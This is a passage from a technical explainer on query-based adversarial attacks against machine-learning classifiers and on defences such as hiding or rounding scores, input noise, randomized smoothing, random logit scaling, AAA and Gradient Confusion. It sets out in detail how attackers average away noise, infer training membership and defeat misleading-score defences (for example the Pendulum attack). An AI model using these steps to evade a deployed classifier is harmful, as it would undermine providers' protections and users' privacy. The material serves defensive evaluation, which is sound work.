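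Results in the same comparison varied widely between models and between images. Attacks on ConvNeXt and ViT, two fairly recent designs, needed more queries per success than attacks on the older ResNet-50, which researchers often use for testing. Some images resisted every attack or required a great many queries, apparently because they lay far from any decision boundary. Such images are hard to attack whether or not the service returns scores.

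How much hiding scores helps a provider depends on whether the attack then needs more queries than the attacker can send. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a guide to AI security from a non-profit group, gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries on a service that allows one a minute. That attack would take about a week, giving the provider time to notice. At the same rate, an attack that needs 500 queries would finish in under nine hours. Attackers can also open several accounts and send queries in parallel, so hiding scores works best when the provider makes accounts hard to obtain.

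### Membership inference without scores

An attacker also doesn't need scores to test whether a record was in the training data. In the crudest method, the attacker sends one query and guesses that the record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly.

On the shopping data from the earlier section, the model from Google's service was right on 99.9% of its training records and 65.9% of new ones. Given 10,000 of each, an attacker who flagged every correctly labelled record as a member would flag 9,990 members and 6,590 non-members, for a precision of 60%. The attack by Shokri and colleagues, which used scores, reached 93.5%. Labels therefore reveal something about membership, but this crude method can't distinguish members from non-members among the correctly labelled records.

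Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, describe a subtler attack that measures how stable a record's label is. Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the records it has seen, so a training record can usually be changed more before its label changes. The attacker sends many slightly altered copies of a record and counts how many keep the correct label, or uses a label-only attack to measure the record's distance to the boundary. If one record keeps its label in 98 of 100 copies and a similar one in only 70, the first is more likely to have been in the training data. This takes 100 queries per record, compared with one if the service returned scores, but it lets the attacker rank the records and identify only the highest-ranked ones as training data.

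*FaceLeaks* (Liew and Takahashi, 2020) tested rounding the scores and returning only the top few against a different membership attack. Companies often build a smaller service on top of a large face-recognition model trained on many people's photographs. The researchers tested whether someone who could query only the smaller service could tell whose photographs had trained the large model.

When the service returned confidence scores, a single photograph revealed almost nothing about whether a person's photographs were in the training data. The researchers then used 50 photographs of each person and measured how the outputs varied across them, because training tends to make the model represent photographs of the same person similarly. They tested 200 people whose photographs were in the training data (members) and 200 whose photographs were not (non-members). They measured success by AUC,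 the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the service returned | AUC with exact numbers | AUC after rounding to one significant figure |
|---|---|---|
| 512 internal features of a face | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of two faces | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Confidence scores for 20 people | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Rounding had no effect on any of the three. One likely reason is that the attack combines many outputs, so the rounding errors tend to cancel. Another is that the scores were rounded to one significant figure, which preserves most of the information in a very small score. It turns 0.0034 into 0.003, while rounding to one decimal place would turn it into 0.0. The result is good evidence that rounding to significant figures offers little protection, but rounding to decimal places removes much more information.

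Returning fewer scores helped to some extent. When the service returned only its top scores instead of all 20, the AUC fell from 0.62 to about 0.57, and returning two scores rather than 15 made almost no difference. With only the top score, the AUC fell to 0.503, hardly better than guessing. The attack relied on the scores for the wrong people, which shorter lists leave out. Liew and Takahashi tested the restrictions only against their own attack, so a label-only method might still have worked.

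### OWASP's advice

OWASP advises providers to give no more detail about confidence than the task requires. They can round scores, replace them with broad ranges or remove them, and should then check that the service still works as intended. OWASP makes an exception for uses where confidence is essential, such as medical decision support and safety-critical decisions, but even there it recommends minimizing the detail, for example by rounding or adding noise.

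OWASP also warns that attackers can estimate a hidden score by sending similar inputs and watching whether the answer changes, as the label-only attacks do. The protection gained from hiding scores depends on the model and its data, so OWASP recommends measuring it.

Its most important warning is that hiding scores can resemble gradient masking, a defence that hides the slope an attacker would follow but leaves the weakness in place. In the spam filter example, a spammer who sees only the label faces a slope of zero almost everywhere, so small changes to a message show no progress. Yet the message with $x_1$ at 0.4 and $x_2$ at 1.1 still gets through, and anyone who finds it another way, or buys it from someone else, can use it.

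If a provider tests its defence only with attacks that need scores, those attacks will fail and the model will look more robust than it is. A fair test has to include a strong label-only attack and a transfer attack.

### What users lose

A label has a threshold built into it. The spam filter blocks a message when the score is above 0.5, which makes sense only if blocking an ordinary message is exactly as bad as letting spam through. Suppose the first mistake costs $c_b$ and the second costs $c_s$. If the scores are well calibrated, blocking is the cheaper choice when

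$$p > \frac{c_b}{c_b + c_s}$$

A law firm might consider losing a client's message nine times as bad as letting a piece of spam into the inbox. It should then block only messages with a spam score above 0.9. If the service returns only labels, the firm can't set that threshold and must accept one that suits somebody else.

If the provider returned only labels but let each customer choose the threshold, an attacker could still find a message's score to within 0.01 by sending it seven times with different thresholds. The provider would have to limit how often a customer could change the threshold.

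Customers can also use scores to decide which cases to send to a person. Liew and Takahashi note that with less information in the output, users can't tell how confident the model is about a particular input. Suppose a filter labels 1,000 messages, and 900 of the labels are 99% likely to be right while the other 100 are 70% likely to be right. The filter will make about 39 mistakes, about 30 of them among the 100 doubtful messages. An employee who uses the scores to find and check those 100 can correct about 30 mistakes. Without scores, the employee can only pick 100 messages at random and will correct about four.

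An "unsure" label would preserve most of this benefit. If the filter returned it for scores between 0.3 and 0.7, the customer would know which messages to check. The spammer could also tell that a change had helped if it moved a message from "spam" to "unsure", but would learn much less than from an exact score. Instead of showing customers the doubtful cases, the provider could review them itself, as with the phishing detector whose uncertain pages went to security analysts, though this requires staff and access to customers' data.

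A doctor may order another test for a scan labelled "benign" with a confidence score of 0.55, but not for one with a score of 0.99. A doctor who saw only the label would have no reason to treat the two scans differently. OWASP gives medical decision support as a reason to keep some confidence information, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* lists medical imaging among the fields where systems deliberately suppress it, partly because of privacy rules.

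OWASP's exception seems the better policy for a system inside a hospital. The users are known staff, and OWASP notes that medical imaging naturally limits how fast anyone can send queries, so an attacker has less opportunity to use the scores. A public website that assesses photographs of moles has neither protection. In both settings, scores help only if they are well calibrated and people interpret them sensibly. A hospital could test whether scores help by showing them to a random half of its doctors and comparing their decisions with those of the rest.

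Without the scores, outside auditors can't check calibration directly. They can still use labels to measure how often a model is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for one group of people than for another. But a model might be right 80% of the time for two groups while claiming 80% confidence for one and 99% for the other. To an auditor who saw only the labels, the model would seem to serve both groups equally well, although customers who relied on the scores would trust far too many of the answers about the second group. The one-bit threshold comparisons described earlier recover part of this information, but only if the provider agrees to offer them.

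Some audits use the same methods as attacks. Liew and Takahashi suggest that people could use membership inference to find out whether a company had trained a face-recognition model on their photographs without consent. In their tests, the attack did little better than guessing when the model returned only the top score. A company that hid the other scores to protect people's privacy would therefore also make it harder for them to find out that it had used their photographs.

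## What does adding noise to inputs achieve, and what does it cost?

A service can disrupt an attacker's search by adding a little random noise to every input before the model processes it. The same input then gets a slightly different score each time. This rarely matters to customers, who mostly want the label and a rough score. But an attacker who compares the scores of two nearly identical inputs is looking for a very small difference, which the noise can hide. The attacker can still average the noise away, so its main effect is to increase the number of queries the search needs.

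Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the simplest version. When a customer sends the input $x$, the service runs the model on

$$x + \nu v$$

where $v$ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve and $\nu$ sets the strength of the noise. The service uses new noise for each query. It doesn't have to retrain the model and runs it only once per query, so the defence takes almost no extra computing.

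### Noise in the spam filter

Suppose the two-feature spam filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature. The filter computes $2x_1 - x_2$ before applying the sigmoid, so the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 0.22. For the original message, which scored 0.818, the score's standard deviation is then about 0.033.

Without noise, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 increased the score by 0.028, so the spammer knew to lower $x_1$ instead. Adding noise to the inputs makes the difference between the two scores uncertain by about 0.047, which is larger than the 0.028 increase. The spammer can reduce this noise by sending each message repeatedly and averaging the scores. Averaging $n$ scores divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so sending each message about 12 times reduces it to half the increase. The comparison then takes about 24 queries instead of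 two.

Taking a larger step requires far fewer queries. Raising $x_1$ by 0.4 changes the score by 0.091, which is about twice the noise even without repeated queries. The table shows how often a single comparison would mislead the spammer about whether a change helped.

| Size of step | Wrong about $x_1$ | Wrong about $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 0.6 | under 0.1% | 3% |

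The earlier random search used steps of 0.6, so it would usually make the same choices with the noise as without it. It ended with a message at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 1.1$, which the noisy filter would label "ordinary" in about 91% of requests. A message on the decision boundary would get through only half the time, so the noise gives the spammer a reason to move the message somewhat past the boundary. But the noise does little to stop a message already well past the boundary, including one the spammer found using a surrogate.

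### Noise and the attacker's step

The main theoretical result from Qin and colleagues concerns the ratio between the service's noise and the attacker's step. A small step $\mu$ magnifies the noise in an estimated slope, just as it magnified rounding errors. The researchers proved an upper limit on the number of queries such an attack needs, which grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)^2$$

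Noise as large as the step raises this limit about sixfold compared with no noise, and noise ten times as large raises it about 230-fold.

A provider can't rely on those multiples, because an attack may need far fewer queries than the upper limit. The paper's result for random search has a similar weakness. It is an upper limit on the probability that noise makes the attacker keep a bad change or reject a good one. For the spam filter with steps of 0.1, that limit is more than 3, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The actual probability is 26% for $x_1$.

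The experiments are better evidence that the ratio matters. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacks generally failed more often when the researchers increased the noise or reduced the step. When the noise and the step were both 0.01 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues say that earlier studies overestimated the effect of small noise because they hadn't considered attackers who take larger steps.

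An attacker can increase the step only so far. The spam filter has the same weights everywhere, but a neural network's slopes change as the input moves, so a large step gives a poor estimate of the slope at the starting point. On ImageNet, when the step rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8% of images for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for Bandits.

*Output Randomization* (2021) describes a similar test with noise added to the scores instead of the inputs. A larger step made ZOO slightly more successful against the noisy model but much less successful against an undefended one.

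### Averaging over randomness

The general form of averaging is called expectation over transformation. If a service applies a random change $t$ to each input, the attacker tries to lower the average of the results instead of any single result. The slope of the average equals the average of the slopes:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))]$$

The attacker can therefore estimate the slope under many random changes and follow the mean.

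Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on obscured gradients, a form of the gradient masking described earlier. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the defeated defences applied random transformations to ImageNet photographs, and its accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

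Athalye and colleagues suggest several ways to detect the problem. One is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change the input. The attack should then succeed every time, because it could replace the input entirely. If it doesn't, the attack is performing badly, and its failures under a limit are not evidence that the model is robust.

According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose random defences now have to include checks for obscured gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a defence can pass the standard checks and still be weak.

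The attackers in the 2018 study had the model and could calculate gradients themselves, so averaging took only computing time. A remote attacker has to send repeated queries to average the results. With 12 repeats per message, 1,000 queries cover only 83 different messages. Noise that is useless against someone who has the model may therefore still protect a service that detects or blocks attackers early.

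Qin and colleagues tested averaging against noise of 0.02, with up to 10,000 queries per image. These were adaptive attacks, meaning they were designed with knowledge of the defence. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when it used one, five or ten noisy responses per measurement.

| Images | Attack | One response | Average of five | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 51.6% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
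| CIFAR-10 | Bandits | 30.4% | 41.8% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 35.0% | 53.3% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 69.9% | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet | NES | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet | Bandits | 39.6% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| ImageNet | SimBA | 10.9% | 12.2% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | Square Attack | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |

Averaging cut the failures of Square Attack, already the most successful of the four attacks, by more than half on both sets of images. The researchers conclude that averaging has a limited effect, but this fits NES better than Square Attack. NES did slightly worse on ImageNet with averaging because the repeats left fewer queries for further steps.

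In practice, the query budget limits averaging. With unlimited repeats, the attacker would know the exact average score for any input and could search for a lower average as if there were no noise. Qin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little from averaging, which is that their limit on the attacker's error doesn't fall to zero even with unlimited repeats. That result probably reflects how the proof works more than how well the defence works.

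### Retraining and noise inside the network

A provider can use stronger noise if it first trains the model to handle noisy inputs. Qin and colleagues did this by briefly retraining their models on noisy images. They also tried input noise on a model built with adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial inputs and trains the model to classify them correctly.

Other defences put noise inside the network. RSE adds random noise to the input and to the values that pass between layers. PNI combines adversarial training with noise in the input or weights of each layer. An attacker still sees only scores that vary from one query to the next, and can average them in the same way.

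The next table compares these defences on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues chose the step size and number of repeats that worked best for each attack, so these tests are harder than those in the previous table. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES success | Bandits success | Square Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
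| None | 96.6% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 52.2% | 88.4% |
| Input noise of 0.05, after retraining on noisy images | 92.4% | 48.4% | 15.9% | 62.2% |
| RSE | 84.1% | 60.4% | 62.8% | 75.7% |
| PNI | 87.2% | 27.5% | 17.6% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training alone | 89.5% | 19.3% | 37.7% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial training and input noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 15.8% | 10.9% | 27.0% |

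Input noise alone gave little protection against a well-tuned NES or Square Attack. NES succeeded on 95% of images in this test but on at most 56% in the averaging test, which used the same strength of noise and a fixed step of 0.001. The two tests may have used different networks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that choosing a better step helped NES much more than averaging did. The spammer also gained much more from a better step than from averaging.

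Retraining on noisy images made input noise much more effective and lowered accuracy by only another 1.2 percentage points. Adding noise to the adversarially trained model also helped. It cut Square Attack's success rate from 50.1% to 27.0% and lowered accuracy by about two points. The effect of noise inside the network is harder to judge. RSE had the lowest clean accuracy of all, and most attacks on it still succeeded. PNI did much better, but it includes adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its protection came from the noise.

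### Voting over many noisy copies

Randomized smoothing also adds noise to inputs, but for a different purpose. The service makes many noisy copies of each input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If $f$ is the original model, the smoothed model $g$ returns

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each value. According to *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the service can decline to answer when the vote doesn't give enough statistical confidence.

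Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that small changes to the input can't alter the result of this vote. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then the smoothed model gives the same label for every change whose Euclidean size is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

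Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The proof holds for any model, even against an attacker who knows everything about it and can send unlimited queries, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

With noise of 0.5 per feature, the spam filter labels about 91% of noisy copies of the original message "spam". With two classes, $p_B$ is 9% and the formula gives $R = 0.67$. The smallest change that evades the filter, which lowers $x_1$ by 0.6 and raises $x_2$ by 0.3, is exactly this size because the filter's boundary is a straight line. For a model with a curved boundary, the guarantee may cover only part of the distance to the boundary.

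The service has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample, and must do so cautiously to keep the guarantee reliable. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which uses one batch of copies to find the most common label and another to estimate how common it is. The guaranteed distance would typically be about 0.58 with 1,000 copies of the spam message and about 0.66 with 100,000.

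*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports that Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false guarantee. Guaranteeing one answer this way takes about as much computing as answering 100,000 ordinary requests. A service that needs only the vote, without the guarantee, can use far fewer copies.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the noise has to be strong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the guaranteed distance is only about 3.8 times $\sigma$. The next table gives the results on ImageNet, where "correct and guaranteed" means the model was right and no change up to the stated size could alter its answer.

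| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Size of change | Correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so getting even the weakest of these guarantees lowers accuracy by roughly eight percentage points. The guarantees also cover only small changes. A change of size 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on the scale from 0 to 255. ZOO's changes were about that size, averaging 1.20. But an attack that moves each of a photograph's 268,203 values by 0.05, or about 13 steps, makes a change of size 26, far beyond any guarantee in the table.

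The model usually needs training on noisy images before smoothing works well. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes removing the noise from each copy of an image before classifying it, which avoids training a new model from scratch.

Qin and colleagues point out that smoothing can help an attacker estimate slopes. Random Noise Defense works because each response is unreliable, but a smoothed service averages many responses before it replies. If the service also returned each label's share of the votes, a single query would give the attacker a precise average. A provider that uses smoothing to slow down a search should therefore return only the label.

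### A comparison from October 2026

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, published in October 2026, compares input noise with several defences that change the scores. The researchers took 1,000 random test images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and allowed each attack at most 1,000 queries per image. An attack counted as successful if the model gave any wrong label. The input noise had a standard deviation of 0.01.

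The table shows results for a ResNet-18 model on CIFAR-10. The SignHunter attack determines only whether to raise or lower each value, without measuring slopes.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Success without defence | Success with input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Euclidean size | 82.7% | 11.6% |
| Square Attack | Euclidean size | 87.8% | 24.9% |
| Bandits | largest change to any value | 98.0% | 41.5% |
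| SignHunter | largest change to any value | 99.0% | 66.5% |
| Square Attack | largest change to any value | 99.4% | 80.5% |
| BruSLeAttack | number of pixels | 79.8% | 82.9% |

Under the same kind of limit, noise hindered Bandits more than it hindered Square Attack, probably because Bandits estimates slopes from small differences between scores, which noise easily distorts. Square Attack changes a whole patch at once and checks only whether the gap shrank, so it can tolerate more noise.

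The limit on how much an attack could change an image also made a large difference. The Euclidean limit was 1.0. The per-value limit let an attack change each value by up to 0.05, which allows a Euclidean change of up to 2.8 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. When larger changes are allowed, an attack can change the score more and doesn't have to search as precisely. Without any defence, Square Attack needed an average of 466 queries under the Euclidean limit and 112 under the per-value limit. With a budget of 1,000 queries, it therefore had fewer left to recover from mistakes under the Euclidean limit.

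BruSLeAttack alters few pixels but can change each one drastically. Noise of 0.01 is tiny by comparison, which probably explains why it didn't help. The small rise in the attack's success rate may be chance, since a difference of three percentage points isn't unusual with 1,000 images. Noise can also produce a wrong label by luck, which would raise the success rate if the test counted a single wrong response as a success.

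The results on ImageNet were similar. With ResNet-50, under the limit on the largest change, input noise cut Bandits' success rate from 87.1% to 45.6% and Square Attack's from 99.5% to 83.5%. On the newer ViT-B/16, Bandits' success rate fell from 76.5% to 25.1%.

These figures probably make input noise look stronger than it is. The paper tests averaging against three defences that change the scores, but not against input noise. Qin and colleagues used stronger noise, allowed more queries and tuned the attacks to the defence. In their tests, Bandits succeeded on 52.2% of CIFAR-10 images. A provider that can reliably stop an attacker at 1,000 queries might still get much of the benefit shown in the table, at least against attacks like Bandits.

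### What honest users notice

In the October 2026 comparison, input noise reduced clean accuracy by 1% on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2% on ImageNet. But clean accuracy doesn't show how often the noise changes an answer, because some changes turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Noise of 0.1 per feature changes the label of an honest message with a spam score of 0.55 in about 18.5% of requests. If the filter is well calibrated, 55% of such messages are spam, and the noise reduces accuracy on them only from 55% to about 53%. But a customer who sent the same message twice would get different labels 30% of the time. The noise affects messages with clearer scores much less. At 0.60 the label changes in 3.5% of requests, and at 0.70 in fewer than one in 10,000.

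Adding noise also changes the confidence scores. In the same comparison, the total change in a photograph's scores averaged 0.11 across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and reached at most 1.03, out of a possible 2. A customer who has a person review doubtful cases would sometimes send different cases for review on different days. Someone investigating a complaint might also be unable to reproduce the original answer unless the service had recorded the noise.

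OWASP suggests a way to avoid most of these drawbacks. The service runs the model on both the original input and a distorted copy. If the results are close, it returns the result for the original. If they differ strongly, it returns the result for the distorted copy and can raise an alert. This at least doubles the computing required. It is also better suited to catching finished adversarial inputs than to slowing the search for them, because an attacker would still receive exact scores whenever the two results were close, which could be true for most of the search.

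A service could also calculate the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same message always got the same noise. Customers would then get consistent answers, and an attacker would learn nothing more by resending a message. But the attacker could still average the noise away by sending many slightly different versions of the message.

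## Can a service return scores that mislead attackers?

A service can change the model's scores before returning them, either randomly or by choosing false scores that steer the attacker in the wrong direction. In tests, several of these methods stopped most score-based attacks without changing any labels. But a method that keeps the labels can't protect a model better than hiding the scores, because an attacker can always ignore the scores and use only the labels. The reason to alter scores instead of hiding them is that customers may still find them useful, so the quality of the altered scores matters as much as their effect on attackers.

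### Adding noise to the scores

*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) studies a service that adds independent random noise to every score. Suppose the two-feature spam filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its spam score. The noise in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.014. When the spammer raises $x_1$ by 0.1, the true score rises by 0.028, so the noise misleads the spammer only about 2% of the time. With a step of 0.00001, the true score would rise by only 0.000003, and the spammer would have to send each message more than 20 million times to average the noise down to the size of the change.

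The paper's most impressive figures assume that the attacker uses very small steps. On an ImageNet model, a step of 0.00001 changed a typical score by 0.00000005, and Aithal and Li estimated that noise of 0.01 would multiply the attacker's queries by about 10 billion. They argued that larger steps wouldn't help the attacker, because they make slope estimates less accurate.

That argument doesn't apply to random search, which doesn't estimate slopes. In tests reported in *Random Logit Scaling*, Square Attack, which uses random search, fooled an ImageNet model with noisy logits on 87.8% of images, and its successful attacks took 217 queries on average. The settings differ, because these tests added noise to the logits and counted any wrong class as a success. Still, the result shows that the 10-billion-fold increase can't be used to predict what an attacker who takes large steps would need.

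Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, added noise only to doubtful answers. If $p$ is the model's list of scores, the service returns

$$\tilde{p} = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } \max_i p_i > \theta \\ p + v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each score. The service then takes the label from the noisy list. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class usually has to pass through a region where no class scores highly, and there the noise obscures the way.

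With $\theta = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, SimBA's success rate on 100 ImageNet photographs fell from 96.5% to 2%, and the success rate of a version of NES fell from 100% to 8%. The defence also reduced the success of label-only attacks to about zero, because they must work near the decision boundary, where the noise can change the label. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

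Nearly all of the errors that the noise adds fall on customers with doubtful cases. Among 1,000 random noise values with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest is typically about 0.32. If a photograph's top score is 0.25 and the rest of its scores are tiny, the service will usually return a random class. Average accuracy barely falls because such photographs are rare and the model often gets them wrong anyway. But these are the cases that a customer would most want a person to review.

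The threshold also leaves a gap. A photograph on the boundary between two classes may score 0.49 for each, and the service adds no noise because both scores are above 0.3. An attacker who will accept any wrong class may be able to reach such a boundary without triggering the defence. The paper's main results cover only attacks that aim for a chosen class.

### Multiplying the logits by a random number

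Random logit scaling changes the scores without changing the label. For each query, the service picks a random number $m$, usually between 0.5 and 10, and multiplies every logit by it. The ratio between any two scores then changes from $p_i/p_j$ to

$$\frac{\tilde{p}_i}{\tilde{p}_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

Since $m$ is positive, the class with the highest score stays in first place.

Suppose the multipliers for the spammer's first three queries are 0.8, 0.6 and 3. The true scores are 0.818 for the original message, 0.846 after raising $x_1$ and 0.802 after raising $x_2$. The filter returns 0.769, 0.735 and 0.985, so the spammer concludes that raising $x_1$ helps and raising $x_2$ hurts, which is the opposite of the truth. Other multipliers would have led to the right conclusion, and the spammer can't tell whether the conclusion is right.

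With up to 10,000 queries per image, the defence cut SignHunter's success rate on a CIFAR-10 model from 100% to 18.8%. It had less effect on Square Attack, which still succeeded on 59.9% of images, and on NES, which succeeded on 79.4%. When the researchers allowed changes of 0.1 per value instead of 0.05, Square Attack's success rate rose to 93.8%.

Averaging repeated responses weakened random scaling, as it does input noise. In a test with 1,000 rounds of Square Attack, averaging ten responses per measurement raised the attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% against random scaling, and from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise of 0.01. Random scaling therefore held up better, but the success rate against it reached 74.1% in a further test with 100 responses per measurement.

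An attacker who sees at least three scores can do better than averaging. Multiplying the logits by $m$ also multiplies the gaps between them by $m$, so the ratio of two gaps stays the same. In the mail filter with three classes, the original email had logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The gap between first and second place is 1.0 and the gap between first and third is 1.9, so their ratio is 0.53. For the reworded email, the gaps are 0.85 and 1.8, and the ratio is 0.47. The spammer therefore learns from a single query per email that the rewording helped, whatever multipliers the filter used.

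This trick needs precise scores. At a multiplier of 10, the original email's newsletter score would be about 0.000000006, which would be lost if the service rounded its scores. But in the paper's setup, the service returns the scaled logits, which would give the attacker enough precision. The paper's adaptive attack used only averaging, so its results probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

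### Reversing the slope

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced AAA, a defence designed to mislead the attacker. It divides the gap between the top two logits into bands and reverses the slope inside each band. The returned gap therefore grows as the input gets closer to fooling the model, and the attacker moves the input back the other way. The returned gap jumps at the edge of each band, which keeps it close to the true value overall.

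In the simplest version, if a band has its midpoint at $c$, the service replaces a true gap of $z$ with

$$\tilde{z} = c - (z - c) = 2c - z$$

In the two-class spam filter, the gap between the logits is the log-odds of the spam score. Suppose the bands are 1 wide. Log-odds between 1 and 2 then come back as $3 - z$, and the spammer's first three queries give these results:

| Message | True log-odds | Returned log-odds | True score | Returned score |
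|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Raise $x_1$ by 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.846 | 0.786 |
| Raise $x_2$ by 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.802 | 0.832 |

Both conclusions are now wrong, and the spammer can't correct them by resending the messages, because the filter returns the same scores every time. If the spammer acts on these conclusions and raises $x_1$, the message looks more like spam.

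Larger steps move the log-odds out of the band. When the spammer lowers $x_1$ by 0.6, the true log-odds fall to 0.3, which is in the next band down, and the filter returns 0.668. This score is lower than 0.818, so the spammer keeps the change. Raising $x_2$ by 0.6 then flips the label, and the message gets through after the same four queries as on the undefended filter. A provider can widen the bands to contain larger steps, but the returned scores will then be less accurate.

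Honest customers receive the false scores too. A message with log-odds of 1 gets a spam score of 0.88 instead of 0.73, while one with log-odds just below 2 gets 0.73 instead of 0.88. The law firm that blocks messages with a spam score above 0.9 would block a message with a true score of 0.886, because the service returns 0.950, and let through one with a true score of 0.948, because the service returns 0.891.

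The full version of AAA reduces this harm by searching for logits whose top-two gap matches the misleading value and whose top score stays close to a well-calibrated one. A service with ten classes can often do both because it can raise or lower the second score and offset the change with the other eight. The spam filter can't do both because it has only two classes, so the gap determines both scores.

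Chen and colleagues tested AAA on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, the undefended model classified 0.09% of images correctly. The same model classified 80.6% correctly with AAA and 49.2% with input noise, while an adversarially trained model classified 67.4% correctly. With AAA, accuracy on unattacked images stayed at about 94.8%.

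### Attacks designed for AAA

An attacker who knows that the slopes are reversed can search in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues tried this against the simple version, and the model's accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They also built a smoother version, AAA-sine, in which the returned gap rises and falls in a wave. Reversing direction hardly helped against it, and accuracy stayed above 76%.

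*Random Logit Scaling* introduced Pendulum, a stronger attack on AAA-sine. The attacker starts by keeping changes that shrink the returned gap. After a fixed number of consecutive failures, the attacker switches to keeping changes that widen the gap, then switches back after another run of failures.

The simple version of the spam filter shows why this works. With small steps, the spammer drifts towards true log-odds of 2 and gets stuck there, because that is where the returned value is lowest in the band. If the spammer then keeps changes that raise the returned score, the message moves back to true log-odds of 1. Just below 1, the returned log-odds drop from 2 to almost 0, so the spammer can cross into the next band after switching direction again. With enough switches, the spammer can move the message through the last band to the boundary.

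On CIFAR-10, Pendulum raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks needed 2,946 queries on average instead of 115. A provider that detects attackers within a few hundred queries might therefore still get most of the benefit of AAA.

### Choosing scores by their effect on the slope

Gradient Confusion Defense, the newest of these methods, uses the model's gradients to calculate which false scores would mislead the attacker most. AAA, by contrast, reverses the returned gap without checking how the input affects it.

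Let $f(x)$ be the true gap between the top two scores and $\tilde{f}(x)$ the gap in the scores that the service returns. The service tries to solve

$$\min_{\tilde{p}} \; \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde{f}(x) \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p - \tilde{p} \rVert_1 \le \xi$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. The second part limits the total change to the scores to $\xi$, which the researchers set to 0.5. The largest possible change is 2. The returned scores must also add up to 1, and the class with the highest score must stay the same.

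The exact problem is circular because the slope of the returned scores depends on the scores that the service is still choosing. The researchers avoid this by assuming that the true and returned logits respond to the input in the same way. The service then solves the simplified problem numerically and rescales the scores so they add up to 1. If a different class now has the highest score, the service swaps that score with the score of the original top class. For ImageNet, the service directly adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save time.

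The calculation adds about 15% to the time the model takes to answer. It also needs the model's gradients, so a provider couldn't use it on a decision tree, which has none.

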